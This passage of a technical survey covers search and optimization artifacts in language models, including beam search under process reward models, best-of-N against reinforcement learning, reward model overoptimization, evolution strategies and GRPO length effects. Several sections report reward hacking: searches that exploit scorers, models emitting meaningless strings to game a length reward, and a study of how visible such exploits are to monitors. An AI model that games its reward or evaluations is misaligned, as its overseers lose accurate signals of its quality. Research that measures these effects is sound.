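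Loops can also mislead researchers about what training has improved. In Fan's experiments, 25 steps of GRPO raised the greedy accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 9.4% to 63.4%, and Fan attributes the gain to fixing repetition loops. A researcher who measured only greedy accuracy could have mistaken this for a large gain in mathematical skill.

Low temperature harms stronger models less. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of writing code for three-dimensional models, found no measurable difference in quality between temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Pro. Greedy decoding did make the smaller Flash models produce much longer reasoning, with Flash Lite using about 63,000 tokens per task when working from text. Temperature 2.0 was the worst setting for every model. Ordinary sampling does not prevent all loops, however. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), which used problems designed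 to provoke loops, found that loops in long calculations persisted at temperature 1.0.

Developers recommend temperatures well above zero for several reasoning models. Farid reports that DeepSeek's model page for R1 recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, and that the page for Qwen3 recommends 0.6 in thinking mode and warns against greedy decoding. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gives OpenAI's recommendation for GPT-OSS-20B as 1, which is also the documented default for Gemini 3. In Farid's test on school mathematics, the smallest Qwen3 model was most accurate at the recommended 0.6. Below that, it kept reworking the same step until it ran out of tokens.

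## Widening and pruning a search guided by a scorer

Chess programs provide the oldest examples of behavior caused by cutting a search short. A program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead, rates the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force.

Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and the opponent can capture a trapped bishop on the sixth. If the program first offers a pawn that the opponent has to take, the bishop's capture is delayed until the eighth move, beyond the search limit. The search now finds the loss of a pawn instead of a bishop, so the program gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop too. Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in the 1970s. It is a search artifact because looking eight moves ahead would reveal the bishop's loss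 without any change to how the program rates positions. Another delaying move could still push the capture past the new limit, so programs also follow captures beyond the limit until the position is quiet.

Null-move pruning is a shortcut that causes a different error. The program skips the turn of the player to move. If that player still stands well after the opponent's free move, the program assumes that a real move would be at least as good and stops examining the line. The assumption fails in zugzwang, a position in which every legal move is worse than passing. The program can then rate a lost position as safe because it never examined the player's legal moves. Such positions are common in endings with only kings and pawns, so programmers usually switch the shortcut off there.

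### Expand, score, cut, repeat

Step-level beam search cuts written solutions in a similar way. Each extension is a whole reasoning step, usually a line or a paragraph, and a process reward model ranks the partial solutions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, describe the loop:

1. Sample N first steps from the language model.
2. Score each one with the process reward model.
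3. Keep the best N/M and discard the rest.
4. Sample M next steps from each survivor, which makes N candidates again, and go back to scoring.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four partial solutions and writes four continuations of each. It stops when the solutions are finished or after 40 rounds. It then adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. (Snell and colleagues call M the beam width, while most other papers use the term for the number of partial solutions kept.)

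The scorer was trained on estimates of how often the model reached the right answer when it completed solutions from each step. The score therefore estimates a step's average value, and a search guided by it can discard the best path even when the estimate is exact, as Rohatgi and colleagues showed with a constructed example.

### Beam search against best-of-N

Snell and colleagues ran their comparison on 500 competition-level school problems with a version of PaLM 2, an older Google model. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the system could write only a few solutions per problem. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind best-of-N.

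The result also depended on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget rose, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-N, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. They suggest that the scorer is mostly right about easy problems, so a stronger search mainly amplifies the scorer's remaining errors.

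Strong search also caused some solutions to end in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others to be only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues take these as signs that the search exploited the scorer, but they give examples rather than counts. One plausible reason for the repetition is that they scored a finished solution by its last step, and a step that restates a correct result contains no mistake.

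The paper also tests lookahead search, which writes up to three further steps before scoring a partial solution. This should make the ranking more accurate, but the method generally did worse than the others with the same compute. The paper attributes this to both exploitation of the scorer and the compute used to look ahead. Three extra steps quadruple the compute per candidate, so the search could consider only a quarter as many candidates, which may explain the result even without exploitation.

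*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) repeated the comparison on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Every method used the same 7B model from Alibaba and the same process reward model.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored by the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, four kept | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
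| Always extending the highest-scoring partial solution | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight samples right | 79.8% |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a partial solution by the scores of completed ones, was statistically different from best-of-8. The method in the fourth row stopped at the first solution it completed, so it relied most heavily on scores for partial solutions, and it lost about 27 points.

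The tree searches generated many more tokens than best-of-8 but returned solutions with fewer steps and fewer tokens. Because the model and the scorer stayed the same, the shorter length is an artifact of the search. The scorer probably contributed, though. Pruning at random would not change the typical length, as long as the search treats finished and unfinished solutions alike, so the scores must have favored partial solutions that led to short solutions.

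### Summaries that shrink and then grow

Widening a beam can also make outputs longer. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) studied beam search on models trained on human preferences, with no separate scorer. They proved that if training fully optimizes the penalized objective described earlier, beam search on the model's own probabilities amounts to a search for high reward, with a bonus for texts that were probable under the original model.

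One experiment used a 6B model that the research group CarperAI had trained by reinforcement learning to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared 256 of its summaries with ones that people had preferred. With two beams, the summaries were shorter and won more often than with one beam. With five and seven beams, they became much longer and won less often. Models trained with DPO improved up to five beams, but beyond that their summaries also became much longer and won less often.

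GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so judge bias is unlikely to explain its low ratings for the long summaries. In one example with 20 beams, the model finished its summary and then copied the original post until it reached the length limit. Each copied token lowers the output's total probability only slightly, because the next word is almost certain.

The evidence for the shortening at two beams is weaker than for the later growth. It comes from one model, and the single-beam setting used ordinary sampling at temperature 1, so moving to two beams also introduced a preference for probable text. Still, wider beams shortened translations and lengthened these summaries, so width strengthens whatever preference the scores contain rather than having a fixed effect on length.

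### One algorithm with two scorers

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence on the scorer directly. They ran step-level beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At width k, the search generated k continuations of each of its k partial solutions and kept the best k of the k² candidates, so a width of 1 involved no selection.

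One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it (lower is better). The other was Math-Shepherd, a separately trained process reward model.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
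| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Widening the beam changed accuracy by between −5.4 and +0.1 points with perplexity as the scorer, and raised it by 3.4 to 8.9 points with the reward model. The effect of width therefore depends on the scorer.

The gains are better established than the losses. If the two widths are treated as independent, each gain is about two standard errors, while Llama's loss of 5.4 points is about 1.5. These standard errors include differences between subjects that affect both widths alike, so a paired comparison could be more decisive.

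Dalal and colleagues also describe a biology question in which the search chose a wrong path, scored −3.0405, over the right one, scored −3.0496. In 44.3% of 2,770 biology selections, the best two scores differed by less than 0.1. They propose such small margins as a warning sign, but the top two scores in a large group are close even when the scorer is good, and both paths may be right.

They also examined 25 cases in which a search of width 1 gave the right answer and one of width 4 gave a wrong answer, and reported that the wrong solutions consistently scored higher. This is weak evidence that the scorer is harmful, because a wider search finds higher scores whether its answer is right or wrong.

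### Testing the critical width

Dalal and colleagues explain their results with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates. They assume that one of n candidates is right, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by a gap Δ, and that the scorer adds normal errors with standard deviation σ to every candidate. The best of the n − 1 wrong scores is inflated, as in best-of-N, by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This equals the gap when

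n = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

The paper predicts that search will degrade performance beyond this number. The gap must be at least 2.33 times the noise for widths up to 4 (16 candidates) to stay within the limit.

The assumptions don't lead to that conclusion. If the gap were zero, all n scores would follow the same distribution and the right candidate would win one time in n, exactly as often as in a random pick. A positive gap can only raise its chance. When the gap equals the noise, the formula sets the limit at 2.6 candidates, but the exact probabilities are as follows:

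| Candidates | Random pick is right | Highest score is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% |
| 16 | 6% | 26% |

With 16 candidates, selection is unreliable but still four times as good as chance. A beam that keeps four of the 16 retains the right one 61% of the time, compared with 25% for a random cut. The approximation is loose at this size, since it puts the best of 15 normal draws 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, while the actual average is 1.74.

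The formula therefore marks where selection becomes unreliable rather than harmful. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative and that search may continue to help beyond that point. They did not measure the gap or the noise, so they inferred the two scorers' limits from the accuracy results instead of using the limits to predict those results. They also did not find a width at which the reward model stops helping, because width 4 already took about a week of computing per subject and run.

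If the losses under perplexity are real, these assumptions can't explain them. Wrong steps might have more variable scores, which also produces a turning point in best-of-N, or perplexity might favor fluent mistakes over correct but unusual steps. A wider beam amplifies both of these scorer faults.

### Losing every valid path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found real scorers that fail in a way independent errors can't explain. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, which just generates many solutions, and counted a problem as solved if at least one returned solution was right. On grade-school problems, beam search with a process reward model led by more than 20 points when each method returned one solution but trailed by about 5 points when each returned 32. On competition problems, beam search with a verifier trained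 on final answers fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32, even though it generated eight candidates for each one it kept.

The deficit was generally larger on harder problems, whereas Snell and colleagues found that beam search did best on moderately hard ones. The two studies measured success differently. Snell and colleagues had the scorer pick one final answer, so a larger share of right answers helped. Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 32 answers was right, which rewards variety.

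Even random pruning reduces variety. In the earlier calculation, with 32 of 256 candidates kept in each round, two randomly chosen survivors would descend from the same first step 24% of the time after ten rounds. The comparison with repeated sampling therefore reflects both the scorer's mistakes and the variety lost when survivors share a first step.

To find where searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the verifier discarded all the valid partial solutions available at some step. Random pruning would sometimes do the same, especially when valid partial solutions were rare, so this figure alone doesn't show that the verifier's ranking did harm.

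In a further test, Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed ranking with a random draw that favored high scores, and varied how strongly it did so. At the weakest setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. Pruning with this nearly random draw kept at least one valid path more often than the ranking did, by 6.1 points on competition problems and 11.2 points on problems from difficulty levels left out of the training data. If the scorer's errors were independent and of equal size, a ranking that favors valid paths on average couldn't do worse than chance. However, Yu and colleagues measured only single pruning steps and did not test whether random pruning throughout a search would solve more problems.

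This is probably because similar partial solutions get similar scores. If the scorer overrates one mistaken approach, variants of it can fill the whole beam, while a random draw spreads over several approaches. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) introduces a pruning rule for this case, which keeps partial solutions that score well but differ from one another. On 500 competition problems with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64 solutions, the rule reached 70.2%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary step-level beam search and 65.8% for best-of-N, all with the same model and scorer.

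Joo and Klabjan also analyze how the risk builds up. At width 1, the search fails if a single dead end outranks every viable path, while at width 4, at least four dead ends must do so in the same round. This can happen in any round, and the search can't recover a path it has dropped. If each round had a 5% chance of losing all the viable paths, only 36% of searches would still have one after 20 rounds.

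### Cutting early and cutting late

Discarding partial solutions early saves the most computation but relies on the least information. Cinquin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between score and correctness near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. If half the solutions are right and the scores follow normal distributions, a right solution outranks a wrong one 79% of the time near the end and 71% of the time ten steps earlier. Both percentages probably overstate how well the scorer ranks solutions to the same problem, because easy problems tend to get high scores throughout, which raises the correlation.

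*PRM-BAS* (2025), a paper on reasoning about images and text, also reports that its scorer performed worst in the early steps. Its search therefore starts with a wide beam and narrows it as the solution grows, so that the scorer's early mistakes do less harm.

Early scores can still be good enough to guide pruning. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), the system wrote 64 first steps, usually of 512 tokens, and continued only the 16 that a process reward model rated highest. This matched the accuracy of 64 full solutions with less than 30% of the compute. The scores may explain only part of this result, since 16 randomly chosen solutions can sometimes do nearly as well as 64.

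*Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) cut 64 partial solutions to eight after 2,048 tokens and used random cutting as the baseline, which separates the value of the scores from the effect of having fewer solutions. Most of the signals left a higher share of right answers than random cutting would, and signals learned from data did better than unlearned ones. The first 2,048 tokens of a solution therefore contain usable evidence about whether its answer will be right.

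The best time to prune also depends on the criterion. *Slim-SC* (2025) removes solutions that resemble others, on the grounds that similar reasoning tends to reach the same answer. Most solutions begin alike, by restating the problem and defining variables, so the method waits before comparing them. Otherwise, it could remove solutions that would have diverged later.

Pruning late in a search can also do damage. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) runs 32 solutions in parallel and removes those that show many signs of hesitation. On one set of competition problems, an average of 14.7 solutions had already reached an answer before pruning began. On hard problems, aggressive pruning deleted correct answers among these finished solutions unless the system had set them aside. Hesitation predicts future trouble, so it isn't useful for judging a solution that is already finished. With milder pruning, setting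 answers aside made no difference.

### What comes from the cut and what comes from the scorer

The search's width and when it prunes determine how many different openings survive and when a path is lost for good. Both effects occur even when the scores are random or exact. The scorer's errors determine what kind of output the search favors, such as short solutions, repeated steps or a particular mistake, and width affects how strongly the search favors it.

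Sampling can add errors even when the model's probabilities are sound. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyze a beam search that estimates the probability of each next token by drawing samples. A one-in-a-million token that comes up once in 100 draws gets an estimate of 1%, and such overestimates can crowd out the right token. They construct a case in which the search loses the best answer at least half the time if it draws no more than C²/16 samples per step, where C is 1 divided by the probability of the right token. If that probability is 2%, the limit is 156 samples.

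This error comes from the search procedure, because drawing more samples or ignoring tokens with low estimates reduces it without a better model. At that probability, the proof requires a vocabulary of far more than six million tokens, which no ordinary language model has. The proof may be more relevant to searches over whole reasoning steps, where the number of possible continuations is practically unlimited.

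Other experiments change the scorer while keeping the search the same. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) always kept four partial solutions and generated 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. A scorer trained on automatically guessed step labels did much worse than the paper's own, and its results varied more with the number of continuations. Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the scores on 100 problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while the rule that keeps dissimilar solutions lost 1.4%. The noise was the same for both rules, so the damage from a scorer's errors also depends on how the search prunes.

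## One reward pursued by different optimizers

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning can optimize the same reward from the same starting model, so researchers can compare them while changing only the optimizer. They still have to choose the point at which to compare results, because most side effects grow as optimization continues.

Comparing optimizers at equal reward, or at equal distance from the starting model (usually measured by KL divergence), is more informative than comparing them at equal compute. One method may gain more reward from the same compute, and its outputs may then look stranger only because it has optimized further. Best-of-N also spends compute on N outputs every time someone uses the system, while training spends it once.

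### A five-output example

Wahi's five-output example, a calculation rather than a language-model experiment, shows how much the point of comparison matters. An earlier section used it with one faulty scorer, here called A. Another scorer, B, has its worst fault in a different place.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
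| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two rare outputs, and scorer B overrates the most common one. Wahi applies three methods to each. Best-of-n goes up to n = 4,096. Penalized maximization lowers the penalty strength β to as little as 0.05. The third method is a stand-in for prompt optimization. It can only shift probability along a fixed scale that runs from a to e, and only by a limited amount. At their strongest settings, the methods give these results:

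| Method | Favorite under A | True quality | Favorite under B | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4,096 | e (almost 100%) | 0.10 | a (almost 100%) | 0.00 |
| Penalized maximization | d (47%) | 0.40 | a (89%) | 0.09 |
| Restricted shift | c (47%) | 0.60 | a (92%) | 0.04 |

The three methods favor three different outputs when the fault affects rare outputs, but they all favor the affected output when it is a common one, and the restriction then gives no protection.

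The restricted method looks safest under scorer A, but it stops at an average score of 0.79, while the others reach higher scores. At 0.79, the ranking in the table is reversed, with best-of-n at a true quality of 0.68, penalized maximization at 0.67 and the restricted method at 0.60.

### Two curves for one reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic comparison of optimizers on real language models, in this case OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on those labels. They optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked the score from the large one, which they called the gold score. The two optimizers were best-of-N and Proximal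 Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO.

The gold score first rose and then fell under both. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting quality at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting quality at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. Measured against its own peak, reinforcement learning therefore declines more gradually. Its formula can't hold very close to the start, where it has an infinite slope.

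Gao and colleagues found these shapes by trial and error. They chose the one for best-of-N using data up to n = 1,000, but it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning had to diverge much further than best-of-N before it improved the gold score, and also before it degraded it. This is partly because divergence grows differently in the two methods. In best-of-N, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per answer. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

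Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized, because a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. Wahi gives a small example in which three worthless outputs are equally probable and the scorer wrongly gives one of them a 1. Shifting probability away from that output can move the model 0.28 nats from the start while cutting the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Shifting probability toward it raises the overestimate to 0.40 after a move of only 0.013 nats.

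The two optimizers looked much more alike in a fairer comparison, at equal scores from the small reward model, though they still differed. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold score than best-of-N for the same rise in the small model's score, but later peaked at a higher gold score. It is unclear how far this difference generalizes, because the study used one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings. The gold model also had the same architecture as the small ones, so they may have shared errors that human judges would not make.

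*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. It found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. This doesn't show that the curve fits better than the best-of-N formula, which is a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence.

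### When a perfect ranking is not enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. It also proves that policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, can be very slow with the same reward model.

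Suppose a model writes a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, so best-of-2 returns the good answer 75% of the time with either. Basic policy-gradient training pushes an answer up in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average reward. For the good answer, that is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.5 × (0.51 − 0.5) = 0.005 with the second, so training starts 50 times more slowly with the second. GRPO would remove the difference in this example because it divides by the spread of the rewards in each group. However, Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO.

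In general, the minimum time needed for a given improvement depends on the variance of the reward over the outputs the model actually writes. This minimum scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with a large reward model again standing in for human judgment. They built a reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised true quality more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, including one with a variance of 0.63 that correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of Pythia's own outputs. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward directly. In longer runs, true quality leveled off sooner with the learned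 reward models and sometimes fell.

The same reward model can be the best choice for one optimizer and a poor one for another. A poor choice slows learning, though this disadvantage might disappear with enough training. But developers usually stop after a few passes, so speed affects the trained model they end up with.

### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

Prompt optimization raises a reward by rewriting a model's instructions without changing its weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared it with reinforcement learning on three tasks whose rewards had known, exploitable flaws. The paper used GEPA, a method in which one model performs the task and another reads its answers and rewards and proposes better instructions. GEPA keeps the instructions that raise the reward. Both methods used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B as the model performing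 the tasks.

Reinforcement learning took roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to this model as prompt optimization before it stopped improving. With equal compute, its training would have barely begun. It eventually reached a higher reward, which no prompt fully matched on two of the three tasks.

Biddulph and Carroll therefore compared systems that exploited the flaw about equally often. When exploitation was frequent, the optimized prompts described the strategy more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. This makes sense because a prompt has to put a strategy into words for another model to follow, whereas training can change the weights without describing it. When a language model deleted the instructions describing the strategy, exploitation fell and true performance rose.

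The monitoring advantage of prompts may be limited to simple exploits. Biddulph and Carroll chose flaws that a model can exploit without written reasoning, and they expect more complex exploits to be about as visible in reasoning as in prompts. In most prompt runs, they told the rewriting model to look for flaws in the reward because it was otherwise reluctant to suggest them. A smaller analysis suggests the prompts are easier to monitor even without this instruction. The rewriting models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the methods being compared differ in the models involved as well as the search.

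### Searching with noise in the weights

Evolution strategies also change a model's weights, but without computing gradients. In each iteration, the method makes N copies of the model and adds random noise to every weight of each copy. It scores the copies and then updates the original:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (Z × noise)

Here α is the step size and Z is a copy's reward, rescaled so that the rewards of all copies have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The original therefore moves toward the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in copies that scored below average.

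*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models with billions of weights, using only 30 copies. It compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO on Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies outperformed both on all seven models tested, with an average gain of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO.

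Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reused the evolution strategies code with a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons. Two models appear in both studies, with these accuracies on Countdown (for Qiu and colleagues, the better of two GRPO settings):

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
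|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For both models, GRPO's accuracy differs more between the studies than the two methods' accuracies differ within either study. This may be partly because Abdi and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached during training. Even so, the accuracy results reflect how each team set up GRPO more than the difference between the two kinds of search.

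Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7B model to give short answers, rewarding only how close each answer came to the length of the shortest correct one. At nearly equal reward (0.92 against 0.91), the model's KL divergence from its starting point was 0.81 nats with evolution strategies and 1.59 with GRPO. Reward also varied less across four runs with evolution strategies (a standard deviation of 0.008, against 0.038 with GRPO). With little or no KL penalty, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which models trained with evolution strategies never did. But four runs per setting is a small sample, and the averages exclude the models that exploited the reward in this way.

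Abdi and colleagues found a drawback of evolution strategies that this experiment could not reveal. As evolution strategies trained a model on Countdown, its accuracy on a common-sense test fell about 10% from its best level, and kept falling after Countdown accuracy had leveled off. With GRPO, accuracy on the common-sense test stayed stable.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, help reconcile the two findings. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row with evolution strategies and with GRPO, using no KL penalty in either case. On Countdown itself, evolution strategies again moved the model's outputs less than GRPO did (0.21 nats against 0.38). But training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats under evolution strategies and 0.01 under GRPO. Which optimizer keeps the model closer to its starting point therefore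 depends on the prompts used to measure the change. The off-task drift varied a lot across three runs, so its size is uncertain.

After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. Evolution strategies did not damage every ability, since they gained 2.2 points on a test of following instructions, while GRPO lost 1.3. The damage also depended on the length of training. With 300 iterations per task instead of 100, evolution strategies gave the highest accuracy on every task when the model was trained on that task alone, but when it was trained on the tasks in sequence, its accuracy on earlier tasks clearly fell.

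Hoy and colleagues explain the drift as a random walk. Most directions in a space of billions of weights hardly affect the reward. Along those directions the rewards carry no information, so the updates are pure noise. If every direction were like that, the squared length of the total change after T iterations would be

α² × (number of weights) × T / N

With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30) and 4 billion weights, the formula gives the predictions below.

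| Iterations | Predicted length of the change | Measured, evolution strategies | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The GRPO column shows GRPO's measurements after the same tasks. The formula predicts the length of the weight change to within 1% without using any information about the tasks. The useful part of the change is too small to see in these measurements. Even if it were as long as GRPO's whole change after the first task, it would add less than 0.01 to the total. Training on random rewards should therefore move the weights almost as far, so the size of the movement is an unusually clear search artifact.

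### Does noise favor robust solutions?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies resist exploiting the reward because they optimize a distribution of models rather than a single one. Lehman and colleagues had made the underlying argument in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017). Evolution strategies raise the average reward of noisy copies of a model, so a solution does well only if nearby settings of the weights do too. Suppose one setting earns a reward of 1, but 90% of its noisy copies earn 0. Its copies average about 0.1, which is less than the average in a broad region where every copy earns 0.6. A finite-difference method, which tests only tiny changes to the weights, would stay on the narrow peak.

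Lehman and colleagues compared controllers of similar performance for a simulated walking robot and found that those from evolution strategies withstood random changes to their weights much better than those from a genetic algorithm or a policy-gradient method. Biologists call a related property in organisms mutational robustness.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) disputes that evolution strategies is special, arguing that it converges to finite differences as the number of weights grows and that both methods approximate the ordinary policy gradient if the noise is small. Whether the noise counts as small depends on the problem. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the noise on each weight was only 0.0015, but over 4 billion weights it put each copy about 95 units from the original, farther than 100 iterations of training moved the model.

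For language models, the link between robustness and resistance to exploitation remains a hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues don't test it directly. The forgetting that Abdi and colleagues observed shows that robustness to noise, if these models have it, doesn't protect their other abilities.

### Training algorithms and forgetting

Pascanu and colleagues, who argue that the training algorithm affects which solution a network reaches, think researchers judge such algorithms too much by speed.

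Their strongest experiment also concerns forgetting. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits in three successive versions, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They compared plain gradient descent, AdamW (a common algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately) and Shampoo, which also accounts for how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. In each of ten trials, all three algorithms started from the same weights. Pascanu and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately and stopped training on each version according to its test error, to keep differences in speed from distorting the comparison.

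By the end, networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy over all three versions, which Pascanu and colleagues attribute to less forgetting. These networks' internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions. The researchers suggest both results arise because the other algorithms overshoot and then correct themselves, and the wasted movement uses up capacity and disturbs what the network has already learned. In a related test, the network was trained on two digits at a time. With Adam, a close relative of AdamW, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

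The main doubt is whether the result carries over to large models. The networks had one or two hidden layers, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments. The experiment also doesn't show that the more compact representations reduced forgetting, since some other difference between the algorithms could have caused both.

Pascanu and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that changing the model can sometimes have the same effect as changing the optimizer. One way to make a network sparse, with most weights near zero, is to shrink the updates of small weights. Another is to keep plain gradient descent but define each weight as a power of an underlying parameter. With suitable powers and small steps, the two methods produce the same training path, so the sparsity could be attributed either to the search or to how the model defines its weights.

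## Response length and the terms of the reinforcement learning update

In early 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Its responses grew steadily longer during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of this growth may have come from a single division in the GRPO loss, though many people had taken it as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work.

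### The GRPO loss

For each problem, the model writes G responses. GRPO then adjusts the model to increase

(1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t min( ρ(i,t) A_i, clip(ρ(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

where i runs over the responses and t over the tokens of each response. (The loss is the negative of this quantity, and some versions add a KL penalty.) L_i is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio ρ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio further than ε from 1.

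A_i, the advantage, is the reward after GRPO has subtracted the group's average and divided by the standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and k of the G responses are right, the advantages are

right: √((G − k)/k)  wrong: −√(k/(G − k))

When four of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. When only one of the eight is right, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38. The advantages of all the answers in a group always add up to zero.

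Dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard problems more influence. For a group with one right answer out of eight, it raises the total size of the advantages from 44% to 66% of the total for an evenly split group.

Dividing by L_i spreads a response's advantage over its tokens:

| Response | Per token, 100 tokens | Per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right, advantage +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
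| Wrong, advantage −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Long wrong answers get less punishment per token than short ones, and short right answers get more reinforcement than long ones.

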